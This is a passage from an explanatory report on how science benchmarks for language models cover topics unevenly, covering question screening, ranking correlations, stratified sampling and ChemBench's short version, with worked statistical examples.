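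Individual benchmarks missed many more concepts, and all but one lacked at least 30%. Much of that is harmless, since an arithmetic test doesn't need to cover football. When Bohacek and colleagues asked a language model which concepts mattered to each benchmark, it picked between 4.9% and 34.5% of Llama's concepts. Missing relevant concepts are more telling. For example, AGI Eval, a collection of exam questions meant to test reasoning, had nothing for the concept of assessing evidence thoroughly and objectively.

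Bohacek and colleagues checked some findings by hand. For example, the concepts for Cuba and military conflict almost never occurred together in MMLU's exam questions, and a keyword search and manual review confirmed that MMLU has no question on the Cuban Missile Crisis. A chemist could use the same method to check whether a benchmark ever combines, for instance, polymers with ageing. The researchers also ran it on GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, but for these they show only the overall distributions and name no missing scientific topics.

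The method also estimates how well a model does on each concept by averaging its scores across questions, giving more weight to those where the concept is more active. The researchers point out that a low result may only mean that the concept turns up in hard questions. They followed up one low result, for foreign names, with a logic puzzle. Qwen3-4B solved it in eight of ten runs when the characters had no names, and in three of ten when they were called Omar and Mahmoud. This result is suggestive, but it comes from a single puzzle, and a difference this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time.

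The coverage results are fairly stable. They changed little when the researchers removed a random fifth of the questions, and an autoencoder from another model gave similar themes, though not the same list of concepts. The five models were all small, with 2 to 8 billion parameters. A more serious limit for a scientist is that the method can only find concepts the autoencoder has learned. If the model has no internal concept for a rare class of glasses, the method won't detect that a benchmark omits them, and the model's answers about them are likely to be poor. The measure also doesn't account for how often users ask about each concept. Any large body of text mentions some ideas far more often than others, so a benchmark with uneven coverage may still match what users ask.

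### Why well-covered areas are often a model's strong ones

Over-sampled categories may often be a model's strong ones because benchmark makers and models draw on the same textbooks, exam papers and websites.

SuperGPQA reports direct signs of this overlap. Some of its early questions came from exercise websites whose published answers were wrong, and several leading models often gave the same wrong answers with the same faulty working. The paper concludes that the models had probably memorised explanations from such sites. Where a website's answers are right, the same overlap would raise the models' scores.

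The broader argument comes from research on *long-tail knowledge*, meaning facts that seldom appear in the training text. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) survey this research in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*. Web text follows a steep power law, in which a few subjects come up constantly and most come up rarely. They argue that common ways of testing models hide weakness on the rare ones. *RPDR* (2026), which proposes a way to help models look up rare facts, counts a question as long-tail if its subject occurs no more than a set number of times. That paper and later work build on a 2023 finding by Kandpal and colleagues that even large models struggle to retain facts that are rare in their training text. According to *RPDR*, models also tend to confuse such facts with better-known ones. A chemist who asks about an obscure compound, for example, might get an answer that is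 true of a better-known relative.

Kusuma, Qorib and Ng (2026), in *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need*, could check a model's knowledge against its training text because they used Pythia-12B, an open model whose training text is public. For each of 11,266 trivia questions, they searched that text for documents that mentioned the question's key terms and the answer, then used a second language model to judge whether any of those documents answered the question. By this test, the training text contained answers to 94.7% of the questions. The second model's judgements matched those of human annotators 82.8% of the time.

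So the model's training text nearly always contained the answer, yet the model often failed to give it. The researchers also found a supporting document for 94.7% of the questions that an earlier method would have classed as beyond the model's knowledge because its answers were not reliably right. Whether a fact appears at all in the training text therefore explains little about what this model knows, which fits Kandpal and colleagues' view that the number of appearances matters. Kusuma and colleagues also found that the model answered more accurately when they gave it a document from its training text, which suggests that it had not retained the document well from training.

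This supports the idea that a model knows less about subjects that few people write about, but it is only indirect evidence about science benchmarks. The questions were trivia, and Pythia-12B is far weaker than current models. Many scientific questions also depend more on reasoning than on recall. That may be why the early-2025 models did so much better in physics than in chemistry on GPQA Diamond, even though chemistry makes up a larger share of the questions.

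Bohacek and colleagues suggest that gaps in benchmarks can also lead to gaps in models, because developers may overlook, or have little incentive to fix, weaknesses that popular benchmarks don't test. This is their interpretation, and they did not test it.

### Benchmarks that discard what models already know

Some benchmark makers remove questions that current models can answer, which pushes in the opposite direction. Suppose experts submit 100 questions in each of two subjects, and a model can answer 80 in the first and 40 in the second. Its accuracy on all the submitted questions is 60%. If the makers remove every question the model got right, 20 remain in the first subject and 60 in the second. The model's stronger subject shrinks from half of the benchmark to a quarter, and the model scores zero on the remaining questions in both subjects. In the gap formula, screening changes the question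 mix and also lowers accuracy within each category.

Humanity's Last Exam used a strict form of this rule. Before anyone could submit a question, it was tested on several 2024 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1. A short-answer question passed only if every model got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question passed only if at most one model got it right. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 passing questions, which went to expert reviewers who helped narrow them down further.

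The four named models then scored between 2.7% and 8.0% on the finished benchmark. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* describes such low scores as "partially by design" and attributes the few correct answers to chance variation between runs. GPT-4o's score of 2.7% is well below its accuracy on expert questions in general. Screening lowers the scores of later models less, because their mistakes overlap less with those of the screening models. GPT-5, released after the benchmark, scored 25.3%.

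Screening did not make mathematics a small category, even though models like o1 were improving rapidly at it. The organisers wanted mathematics, and contributors evidently supplied enough problems that the models could not solve. The effect of screening on the balance between subjects therefore depends on how many questions people submit in each one. The published totals don't include the number of questions the models eliminated in each subject.

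Other benchmark makers screen less strictly. Wu and colleagues dropped a question only if all four of their screening models answered it perfectly. OpenAI screened draft questions against its own models, which Wang and colleagues expect to bias the results against those models relative to other companies'. GPT-5.2 still scored highest on the olympiad set, with 77% to 76% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and its true lead may have been larger.

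Screening also makes a question with a wrong answer in the key more likely to be kept, because good models will "fail" it. The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam paid for audits and put the rate of expert disagreement with the key at 15.4%. The rate was about 18% in a sample from biology, chemistry and health, so the benchmark may understate a model's ability more in those subjects than in others.

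Errors in marking can do the same without any screening. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) re-examined PHYBench, a set of school, undergraduate and olympiad physics problems, using the 100 questions with public solutions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 26.5%. The model had up to five attempts at each question, but the automatic marker still rejected 56 answers. The researchers traced 40 of these to the marker, 13 to faulty questions or keys, and only three to the model. Removing the 13 faulty questions and correcting the marking raised the model's score to 90.2%.

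## Does strength in well-tested areas carry over to the rest of the field?

Gaps in a benchmark would matter less if a model that did well in the tested parts of a science could be trusted to do well in the rest. A glass chemist could then rely on a score that came mostly from organic chemistry. Results from thousands of models partly support this, but they are more useful for comparing models than for predicting how often a particular model will be right.

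### The case for one general ability

The main evidence is that models which do well on one test tend to do well on others. Researchers usually measure this with Spearman's rank correlation. They put the same models in order of their scores on two tests and count how many places each model moves from one list to the other. With *n* models, no ties, and *d* for the number of places a model moves:

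rank correlation = 1 − 6 × Σ *d*² ÷ (*n*³ − *n*)

The correlation is 1 if the two orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. If ten models typically move by two places, it is about 0.76. Large moves count heavily because the changes in rank are squared. If only the first and last of the ten swap places, the correlation is only 0.02.

Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs. The median is 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories, so a model's rank on one test predicts its rank on a different kind of test almost as well as on a similar one. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes the data as dominated by a single "General Capability" dimension, with a smaller second pattern. On this basis, the group's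 Capabilities Index combines 39 benchmarks into one number.

People who do well on one kind of test similarly tend to do well on others. Psychologists have argued about the cause since 1904, and some attribute the pattern to a general intelligence. If one general ability determined how models compare in every part of chemistry, a test of organic chemistry would rank them nearly as well as a test of the whole field, and the mix of questions would hardly affect the ranking.

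Epoch AI's *benchmark scores are well correlated* points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises the correlation between benchmarks whose results span a long period. A correlation that mostly reflects progress from 2023 to 2026 does little to help someone choose between two current models.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, examined another possible explanation, model size, using scores for 4,395 open models on 19 kinds of puzzle from a collection called BIG-Bench Hard. The rank correlation between two kinds of puzzle averaged 0.64. It was 0.93 for two tasks on looking up attributes in a list, but 0.11 for a task about sports and one about working out who is telling the truth. When Kearns subtracted the part of each score that model size predicted, the average fell to 0.48, so size explains some of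 the agreement, but a moderate amount remains.

Kearns also used factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden quantities that could explain the correlations among many scores. With a standard version, Kearns found one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation that the puzzles share. Kearns's own version includes each model's size and assumes an S-shaped relationship between ability and score. It produced three main factors, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the general ability reported in earlier work is best explained as a stand-in for model size.

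The results don't fully support that conclusion. A version of the analysis with the S-shaped relationship but no information about size gave almost the same three factors (41%, 37% and 14%), so the single factor seems to disappear because of the curve rather than the adjustment for size. Another of Kearns's experiments supports some carry-over. It used the top fifth of models' results on 18 kinds of puzzle, along with the weaker models' scores, to predict how the top models would do on the remaining kind. The average squared error, on a transformed scale, was 1.16, compared with 3.56 for predictions from size alone. The predictions were good for questions about a table of penguins (0.08) and poor for the truth-telling puzzles (4.84).

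These are puzzles rather than science questions, and Kearns warns that the results may not extend to open-ended answers. Still, the results suggest that performance in one area is evidence about performance in another, and that the strength of this evidence depends a lot on the pair of areas.

Even a perfectly general ability wouldn't make a model equally accurate everywhere. Leaving out guessing, the S-shaped curve in its simplest form is:

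accuracy = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

Suppose two models have abilities of 2 and 1. In an area with difficulty 0, they score 88% and 73%. In an area with difficulty 3, they score 27% and 12%. The first model scores higher in both areas, as it would at any difficulty, but we can't predict the second pair of scores from the first unless we know how much harder the second area is.

### GPQA's ranking in six branches of chemistry

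Gu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SciCustom*, tested whether general benchmarks put models in the right order for particular branches of science. Their main aim was to build a custom test for any scientific need that a user can describe. Their system works as follows:

1. A program goes through a large catalogue of scientific concepts, and a language model keeps those about as broad as a textbook chapter. This gives 641 scientific "knowledge units", plus one for material that isn't scientific.
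2. A small language model labels about two million existing questions with the units they involve.
3. Three leading models rank the units by relevance to the user's description, and the program keeps the ten with the best average rank.
4. The program sorts the matching questions by how many of these units they involve. The three models vote on a few questions along the list to find the point where they stop being relevant.
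5. From the questions above that point, the program picks 100 that resemble the whole set in difficulty and readability. A language model turns them into multiple-choice questions.

The researchers ranked ten models with these custom tests, and with GPQA Diamond and other existing benchmarks. They compared each ranking with the models' order on expert-made questions from ChemBench. The table gives the rank correlations for GPQA Diamond, MedQA (the medical licensing questions) and SciCustom.

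| Branch of chemistry | Questions in the expert test | GPQA Diamond | MedQA | SciCustom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organic | 429 | 0.72 | −0.21 | 0.89 |
| Analytical | 152 | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.86 |
| Inorganic | 92 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.67 |
| Materials | 84 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.42 |
| Physical | 165 | 0.21 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| Technical | 40 | 0.03 | 0.72 | 0.86 |

Ten models are too few to establish whether GPQA Diamond is a better guide to which models are stronger in organic chemistry than in technical chemistry, which deals with industrial processes. It appears to be a fair guide for organic chemistry and useless for technical chemistry, but the 95% confidence intervals for the correlations are wide, running from roughly 0.17 to 0.93 for organic chemistry and from −0.61 to 0.65 for technical chemistry. They overlap so much that GPQA could be equally informative about both.

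The MedQA results are another reason for caution. MedQA, a medical exam, matched the technical chemistry ranking exactly as well as GPQA matched the organic one, and it's hard to see why it should. Five existing benchmarks and six branches give 30 correlations, so a few would be high by luck.

The technical chemistry test also has only 40 questions, so each one is worth 2.5 points, enough to move a model up or down the list. The small number of questions can't fully explain GPQA's poor result, because SciCustom reached 0.86 on the same test.

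SciCustom agreed with the experts more closely than any alternative did in all six branches and in four of five health subjects. Some of this advantage may come from the descriptions it received. The organic chemistry description lists specific tasks, such as predicting spectra and counting isomers, and appears to describe the expert test itself. When three master's students checked 50 of the generated questions, they judged 92% correct but only 70% relevant to the stated need.

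Materials science was SciCustom's weakest branch of chemistry, at 0.42. To find out why, Gu and colleagues ranked the same models on a second expert-made materials benchmark, MatSci-NLP, which has 9,466 questions. The two expert rankings correlated at only 0.31. The researchers suggest that materials science is so broad that different tests can measure largely separate knowledge or kinds of reasoning. If so, the top model on one good materials benchmark may not be the best choice for a particular materials laboratory.

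Most of GPQA's correlations here are well below Epoch AI's median of 0.73, probably in part because the ten models are closer in ability than those in Epoch AI's data. The leading models are now even closer, with the top three on GPQA Diamond within 0.75 points of each other in Vals AI's runs in September 2026. That is a difference of one or two questions, so the benchmark can hardly rank them for any branch of chemistry.

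A rank correlation also doesn't measure how accurate the models are. Two tests can rank ten models in the same order even if the best model scores 90% on the first and 40% on the second.

### Strong and weak tasks within one science

*Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* (Song, Lu and colleagues, 2025) shows how much accuracy can vary within a single science. Its benchmark, the Scientific Discovery Evaluation, has 1,125 questions in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics. Experts broke real research projects down into 43 "scenarios", which are kinds of task that recur in research, such as predicting the product of a reaction. They then wrote questions for each scenario or adapted them from existing data.

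GPT-5 scored 85% on 48 questions about retrosynthesis, which is planning how to make a molecule from simpler ones. It scored 23% on 31 questions about working out a molecule's structure from its nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectrum. Chance can't explain a 62-point difference on this many questions. Both are everyday tasks in organic chemistry, and an average score for "chemistry" would be misleading about each.

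General science benchmarks did not reveal the weaker areas. GPT-5 scored 86% on GPQA Diamond, while the best score by any model on the new benchmark was 75% in materials science, 71% in biology, and 60% in both chemistry and physics. Song and colleagues see this as a gap between exam questions and the reasoning that research requires. Difficulty must also contribute, because they included tasks that human experts can hardly do without software. The models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably score higher.

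Models from different companies had much the same weak spots. The researchers compared the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek, this time correlating scores across scenarios instead of across models. In chemistry and physics, every pair of models had a correlation above 0.8. This fits the curve described earlier, in which each area has its own difficulty for all models. A chemist who finds that one leading model is poor at reading NMR spectra should expect its competitors to be poor at it too, until a test shows otherwise. Taking the majority answer from several models may not help much, since they often gave the same wrong answers to the hardest questions.

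The researchers also checked whether success on questions carried over to whole projects. In each of eight projects, a model proposed a solution, a simulator or other program evaluated it, and the model used the result to improve its proposal. Models that did well on questions about molecular properties, gene editing and algebra also did well in the related projects. The models were weak on questions about quantum information and condensed matter, and only one beat a conventional search algorithm in a related physics project.

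In two projects, models did well despite scoring poorly on related questions. In one, no model was good at questions about transition-metal complexes, which are molecules built around a metal atom. Yet three models needed no more than 100 suggestions to find the complex that responds most strongly to an electric field, out of 1.37 million candidates. Song and colleagues think that recognizing which direction to search in mattered more than exact knowledge. Feedback from the simulator probably also helped, because the models could test their guesses and didn't need to get the first one right.

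The top models scored well on retrosynthesis questions but struggled to produce valid multi-step routes, and they did no better than older specialised software. The best language model in this project was GPT-4o, which was older than the others and did not use extended reasoning. Newer models more often wrote molecules that could not exist. An error at any step can ruin a route, so a model that is right 85% of the time on single steps may still rarely complete a long route.

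Song and colleagues give no overall correlation between performance on questions and performance on projects, and eight projects would be too few to estimate one precisely. They also tried only one search method and one way of prompting. Their results support a loose positive relationship, with exceptions large enough to matter to anyone with a single project in mind.

### Has the gap between physics and chemistry closed?

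The 25-point lead for physics on GPQA Diamond in early 2025 shows that strength in one science did not always carry over to another. Balachandran and colleagues also found that the models wrote their longest chains of reasoning on the chemistry problems, and took this as a sign that the models were struggling.

For the best current models, a gap that large between physics and chemistry is no longer possible on this benchmark. GPT-6 Astra got only about seven questions wrong in Artificial Analysis's runs. If all seven were in one of those two subjects, the gap would be about 8 points, although biology could be further behind. But scores this close to the maximum leave little room for any gap, so tests with more headroom are better evidence.

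*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) gives results by research area for newer and older models on the same multiple-choice questions:

| | Biology | Physics | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 81.9% | 84.0% | 82.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.9% | 70.2% | 62.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 65.2% | 66.9% | 44.1% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 56.3% | 43.2% |

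DeepSeek-R1, one of the models in the 2025 study, scores 23 points lower in chemistry than in physics here too. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a gap of 8 points. GPT-5.4 scores nearly the same in both subjects, well below the maximum. On free-response questions, chemistry is still its weakest of the three subjects, but only slightly.

Subject rankings differed in other tests from 2026. In *ScienceArena*, Gemini 3.1 Pro earned 95.1% of the marks in biology olympiads, 89.5% in physics and 86.3% in chemistry. Wang and colleagues found that models did about equally well across subjects. Scores were slightly higher in chemistry than in the other subjects on both their olympiad and research questions, and lowest in physics on the research questions.

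The large lead for physics has mostly disappeared, at least for leading models on exam-style questions. The weakest subject now depends on the test. A laboratory that ruled out language models for chemistry because of the 2025 results would have been relying on outdated evidence a year later.

### Inferring results in an untested area

*Science Edge Evaluation* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 models on 1,116 questions about experimental evidence, such as spectra and microscope images, in chemistry, biology and materials science. It reports each model's accuracy in 17 sub-fields, including organic and physical chemistry, which is enough data to check where current models' strength in one area carries over to another.

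Across all 28 models, rank in organic chemistry predicts rank in physical chemistry very well, with a rank correlation of 0.94. Among the ten models with the best overall scores, the correlation falls to 0.77.

The size of the difference between two models in organic chemistry matters even more for whether they keep the same order in physical chemistry. Of the about 220 pairs that are at least 10 points apart in organic chemistry, only one reverses. GPT-6 Astra is 11 points better than Gemini 3.1 Pro in organic chemistry but 2 points worse in physical chemistry. Of the 76 pairs that are less than 5 points apart in organic chemistry, 27 reverse, or about a third.

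These figures make the general-ability argument look somewhat stronger than it is. Han and colleagues let a question carry several labels, so some questions count towards both sub-fields. Both sets of questions also come from the same benchmark, with the same style and scoring. GPQA and the expert tests in the SciCustom study differed in all these ways, which may be one reason their rankings agreed less.

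A large lead can also disappear for reasons unrelated to scientific knowledge. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 44.8% in organic chemistry, more than twice MiMo-V2.5's 20.4%. In biochemistry it scored only 12.2%, below MiMo-V2.5's 16.9%. Opus 5.5 refused 500 of the benchmark's questions, and the researchers counted every refusal as wrong. They report that safety filters affected Claude models mainly on biochemistry questions about viruses and other pathogens.

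Accuracy carries over much less well than rankings do. All 28 models scored lower in physical chemistry than in organic chemistry, by 2 to 18 points. GPT-6 Astra scored 61.7% in organic chemistry and 44.2% in physical chemistry. Anyone who used the first score to predict the second would have expected about 38 errors per 100 questions, but the model made about 56.

Results from other models can improve an estimate of a model's physical chemistry score based on its organic chemistry score. Scores were about 10 points lower in physical chemistry on average, and subtracting that difference from each model's organic chemistry score gives a figure within 9 points of its actual physical chemistry score. The correction works because physical chemistry is harder for all the models, and it can only be made if several of them have already been tested in that area. If a benchmark has no questions on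 glasses, a glass chemist still has reason to try a model with a high organic chemistry score before a much weaker one, but can't tell from that score how often its answers about glasses will be right.

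## How can sampling by a taxonomy hide weak areas?

A glass chemist therefore needs a benchmark with questions about glasses. Benchmark makers can ensure this by listing the parts of a field in a taxonomy and taking questions from each part. This usually covers a field better than collecting whatever questions are easiest to find, but a model can still be weak in areas that the category scores don't reveal.

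### How stratified sampling works

Statisticians call this method *stratified sampling*. They divide a population into non-overlapping groups, called strata, and draw a separate random sample from each. Statistics Canada's *3.2 Sampling* gives the example of a survey on high school students' part-time jobs. A simple random sample of 25,000 students nationwide would include only a little over 100 from Prince Edward Island, which has less than 0.5% of Canada's population. If the survey takers sample each province separately, they can decide in advance how many students they need from the island.

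Stratified sampling can also make the overall estimate more precise. In a simple random sample of questions, a model's score depends partly on how many happen to come from its strong categories. Fixing the number from each category removes this source of chance. *Chapter 3 Stratification*, from a course on survey sampling, shows that if each category's sample is proportional to the category's size, chance error comes only from variation within categories.

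The chapter describes several ways to divide *n* questions among *H* categories. In the table, *W* is a category's share of the field, and *S* is the standard deviation of the scores within that category. For questions marked right or wrong, *S* is largest when accuracy is near 50%. The numbers are for Model A from the invented chemistry example on a 200-question benchmark, assuming that the field really is 70% organic chemistry, 20% inorganic, 8% polymers and 2% glasses.

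| Rule | Questions per category (organic, inorganic, polymers, glasses) | Standard error, whole field | Standard error, glasses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional: *n* × *W* | 140, 40, 16, 4 | 2.0 points | 24 points |
| Equal: *n* ÷ *H* | 50, 50, 50, 50 | 2.5 points | 7 points |
| Neyman: *n* × *W* × *S* ÷ Σ (*W* × *S*) | 112, 52, 29, 7 | 1.9 points | 19 points |
| Balanced: half equal, half proportional | 95, 45, 33, 27 | 2.0 points | 9 points |

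A simple random sample of 200 questions would have a standard error of 2.2 points for the whole field, so stratifying improves that estimate only a little. Proportional sampling estimates the field's average well but gives almost no information about glasses, because it includes only four questions on them. The balanced rule estimates the average about as well and glasses far better. The equal and balanced rules over-sample glasses, so the tester has to weight each category's score by its share of the field to estimate the field's average.

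A benchmark maker can also take every question in each category up to some maximum. This cap shrinks the large categories, but if only five questions about glasses exist, the benchmark still has only five on that topic.

The Neyman rule gives the most precise overall score by sampling fewer questions where a model's results vary little. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ReLE*, used a version of it to test 304 models on a Chinese-language benchmark of 207,843 questions. Their system first tests each model on 5% of the questions in each category, then concentrates on the categories where that model's results vary most. This cut the cost by 70%, and the ranking had a 0.96 correlation with the one from the full test.

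Asking fewer questions can miss weak spots. Suppose a category has 1,000 questions, and the model fails all 20 on one small topic but gets everything else right. A trial of 5% of the questions has more than a one-in-three chance of including none of those 20. The model would then get a perfect score on the trial, and the system would probably ask few more questions from that category.

A weakness can stay hidden in five main ways, whatever the allocation rule. The categories may be too broad, contain too few questions, or leave out parts of the field. They may divide questions by subject when the model's failures depend on the type of task. The taxonomy may also come from university courses or a language model and omit much of what practitioners do.

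### Strong and weak subgroups in one category

A random sample from a category reproduces the category's mix of questions. If a model does well on four-fifths of them and badly on the rest, a larger sample gives a more precise average, but the average still won't show that the model does much worse on some questions than on others.

The best-known demonstration comes from medical imaging. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) studied a program that looks for 14 conditions in chest X-rays, including pneumothorax (collapsed lung). They measured accuracy by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that the program gives a random X-ray with the condition a higher score than a random one without it. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect program.

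The program's AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87, in line with earlier published results. A radiologist reviewed its errors and found that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube doctors commonly insert to treat the condition. The radiologist then labelled every pneumothorax case in the test set by whether a drain was visible, and 80% had one. The AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The program had apparently learned to use the drain as a clue, so it performed worse on untreated patients, whose lives may depend on the diagnosis.

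A weak subgroup can also be too small to affect the average much. Another program in the study detected 98.1% of 643 hip fractures, but only 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried three ways to find such subgroups. Experts can label more subgroups in advance, but only those they think of. They can look for patterns in the errors, as the radiologist did, but they may miss a rare subgroup. A program can group similar cases and compare the groups' error rates. On the chest X-rays, this produced one group with many errors, in which 17% of cases had drains, and another with few errors, in which 84% did. The same method did not separate the known subgroups in a set of bone and joint X-rays.

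Later work in medicine met the same difficulty. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) notes that sorting test cases by recorded attributes can't reveal failures caused by image features that nobody recorded. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) says that the failures that matter to doctors don't always match the labels developers have. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* advises testing each relevant subgroup separately, which requires someone to have labelled the subgroups.

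We can infer little from the size of these differences about language models answering chemistry questions, but the averaging works the same way, and a broad category can hide a strength as easily as a weakness. ChemBench's analytical chemistry category in practice includes everything from titration to chromatography, but Xie, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *QCBench* that its questions are mostly about tasks such as working out the number of hydrogen atoms from an NMR spectrum. Models did badly on a closely related task, so a low score in this category may be weak evidence of how well they handle titration.

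### Too few questions in a category

Suppose a category has three questions and a model answers all of them correctly. Its score is 100%, but a model with a true accuracy of 37% would also get three out of three about 5% of the time, since 0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37 ≈ 0.05. At 95% one-sided confidence, the result is therefore compatible with any true accuracy from 37% up. For *n* correct answers out of *n*:

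lowest compatible accuracy = 0.05^(1/*n*)

This gives 74% for ten correct answers out of ten and 86% for twenty out of twenty. A model would need 59 correct answers out of 59 to show in this way that its accuracy is at least 95%.

A taxonomy with many small categories will also produce apparent strengths and weaknesses by chance. If a model has a 50% chance of answering any question correctly and takes three questions in each of 40 categories, it will get a perfect score in about five categories and zero in about five others. A reader could easily mistake these for its best and worst subjects.

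QCBench, a set of 350 chemistry problems with numerical answers, shows how a small category can limit a whole benchmark. It has 187 problems in physical chemistry but only 12 in polymer chemistry. To compare the seven subfields more fairly, Xie and colleagues made a balanced version with 84 problems. They used 12 from each subfield because polymer chemistry had no more. Each problem in the balanced version counts for about 8 percentage points of its subfield's score, and the physical chemistry score is based on 12 problems instead of 187.

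### Parts of the field that the taxonomy leaves out

No allocation rule can guarantee questions on a subject that isn't in the taxonomy. Many taxonomies have an "Others" category, which makes the list formally complete but can contain almost anything. *STEMVerse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts 20,374 questions from existing benchmarks into 27 named sub-disciplines of mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology, with an extra category for the rest of each subject. Physics has seven named sub-disciplines, but none for condensed matter or nuclear physics.

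The physics "Others" category was by far the easiest. One model, Qwen3-14B-Instruct, scored 83% on it and between 28% and 55% in the seven named sub-disciplines, probably because the physics questions include PIQA, a test of common sense about everyday objects. A score pooled across all the physics questions would overstate how much physics the model knows and would not show how well it knows nuclear physics.

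A benchmark whose taxonomy follows university courses can cover a field but leave out practical problems in it. *MatSciBench* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) divides materials science into six fields and 31 subfields, following standard curricula and reference books. The subfields include glasses, which many broader taxonomies omit. The 1,340 questions come from ten textbooks with exercise solutions and online access, and the researchers kept only questions whose answer is a number or a formula. An engineer might have to use a photograph of a fracture and a record of the part's use to work out why the part broke. The taxonomy has a field for failure mechanisms, but the filter would exclude this kind of question. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark can't represent every curriculum and may cover some topics too thinly.

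A taxonomy written by a language model could be worse, because a model asked to list the parts of chemistry will probably name the ones people write about most and may leave out the same obscure topics that it answers badly. A model can also narrow an existing list by editing it. In the SciCustom study, a language model kept only concepts about as broad as a textbook chapter, which could exclude a laboratory technique that no textbook gives a whole chapter.

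*From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks* (Sharma, Wolfers and Yıldız, 2025) starts from research papers instead. Its program extracts about 300 key phrases per field from the abstracts without using a large language model. It then finds related sentences in the papers, cuts each one off before a technical term, and checks how highly the model being tested ranks the missing term. The topics are much finer than those in a typical list of subjects, and the test can be updated with a new set of papers.

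In artificial intelligence, models' results on the test based on research papers had a correlation of 0.99 with their results on a test that experts based on a textbook. At least in that field, the choice of source made little difference to how the models compared. But papers leave out a lot of routine work, and a model that can complete a sentence about polymers may still be unable to solve a polymer problem.

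### Failures that follow the type of task

A detailed taxonomy of subjects can still miss a weakness that affects all of them. GPT-5 scored 75% on MatSciBench's questions without images but 53% on the 315 questions with images. On the questions without images, its scores in the six fields ranged only from 73% to 77%. Those field scores alone would suggest that the model is equally good across materials science.

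The type of image also made a large difference. Across the models tested, accuracy was 67% on questions with data tables and 27% on those with plots of mechanical behaviour. Zhang and colleagues attribute 69% of the substantive errors on image questions to misreading the figure. Some image questions may have been harder for other reasons, so we can't attribute the whole 22-point drop to trouble reading images. Still, an engineer who wants help with stress–strain curves couldn't learn of this weakness from the six field scores on text questions.

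Those field scores are similar partly because the fields overlap. For example, a question about how strong a steel must be for use in a spring counts towards materials, properties and failure mechanisms. The published percentages imply that about 900 of the 1,025 text questions count towards materials, and about as many towards structures. These two scores are averages over mostly the same questions, so they could hardly differ much.

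### ChemBench and its 236-question version

Mirza, Alampara and colleagues (2025) describe ChemBench, a benchmark of 2,788 questions, in *A framework for evaluating the chemical knowledge and reasoning abilities* (*Nature Chemistry*). They wrote or collected 1,039 of the questions by hand and produced the other 1,749 partly with programs, often from chemical databases. They labelled each question by topic, difficulty and the skills it requires: knowledge, reasoning, calculation or intuition.

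Running a large benchmark on many models can be expensive, so they also made a short version, ChemBench-Mini, with 236 questions. They chose these as follows:

1. They kept every question labelled advanced, meaning that an expert would need several minutes or hours to answer it.
2. They sampled at most three questions for each combination of topic and skill, such as reasoning in organic chemistry.
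3. They left out all the intuition questions.

Mirza and colleagues included the advanced questions to compare models with chemists more closely on hard tasks, and the cap evened out the mix of topics and skills. They left out intuition to get a quick, fair test that didn't depend on a human baseline. They state that no subset can fully represent the whole benchmark, and report scores for the full set of questions in a supplement.

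Leaving out the intuition questions removed a large category in which models were weak. In 1,000 questions, over a third of the full benchmark, the model has to say which of two molecules a chemist would prefer to pursue early in drug discovery. The models' answers were often no better than random guesses. A model that got 75% of the other questions right and 50% of these would score 66% on the full benchmark, 9 points lower than without them. The short version also keeps all the advanced questions, though, so it isn't simply easier.

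There is good reason to treat these questions separately, because the answer key records which molecule a medicinal chemist preferred after a quick look, and a different answer isn't wrong in the way a wrong formula is. But chemists agreed with one another reasonably well, and the models largely failed to agree with them. A drug company that wants help choosing molecules would learn more from the 1,000 questions than from the 236.

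The paper's best-known finding, that the best models beat the best chemists in the study on average, comes from the short version. Nineteen chemists took part and could use tools such as web search for some questions. OpenAI's o1-preview scored almost twice as high as the best of them. Of the 16 who described their experience, 13 were doctoral students and two had gone beyond a first postdoctoral post. Chemistry World covered an earlier preprint in *Large language models are better than humans at answering chemistry questions*, with a subheading claiming that models beat chemists "in every topic area". The published paper's wording is more cautious, referring to specific questions on many topics.

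A category's score can hide large differences within it. Models did poorly in the category on toxicity and safety but well on one part of it. Judging by a sample of questions, they would have passed a German certification exam on the sale of hazardous chemicals. GPT-4 scored 71% on the sample and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 61%, while the chemists scored 3%, which suggests that the exam tests specialised rules that few of the chemists had learned. A reader who saw only the exam results would think the models were reliable on safety. Some refusals also counted against the models, for example when a filter blocked a question about cyanides.

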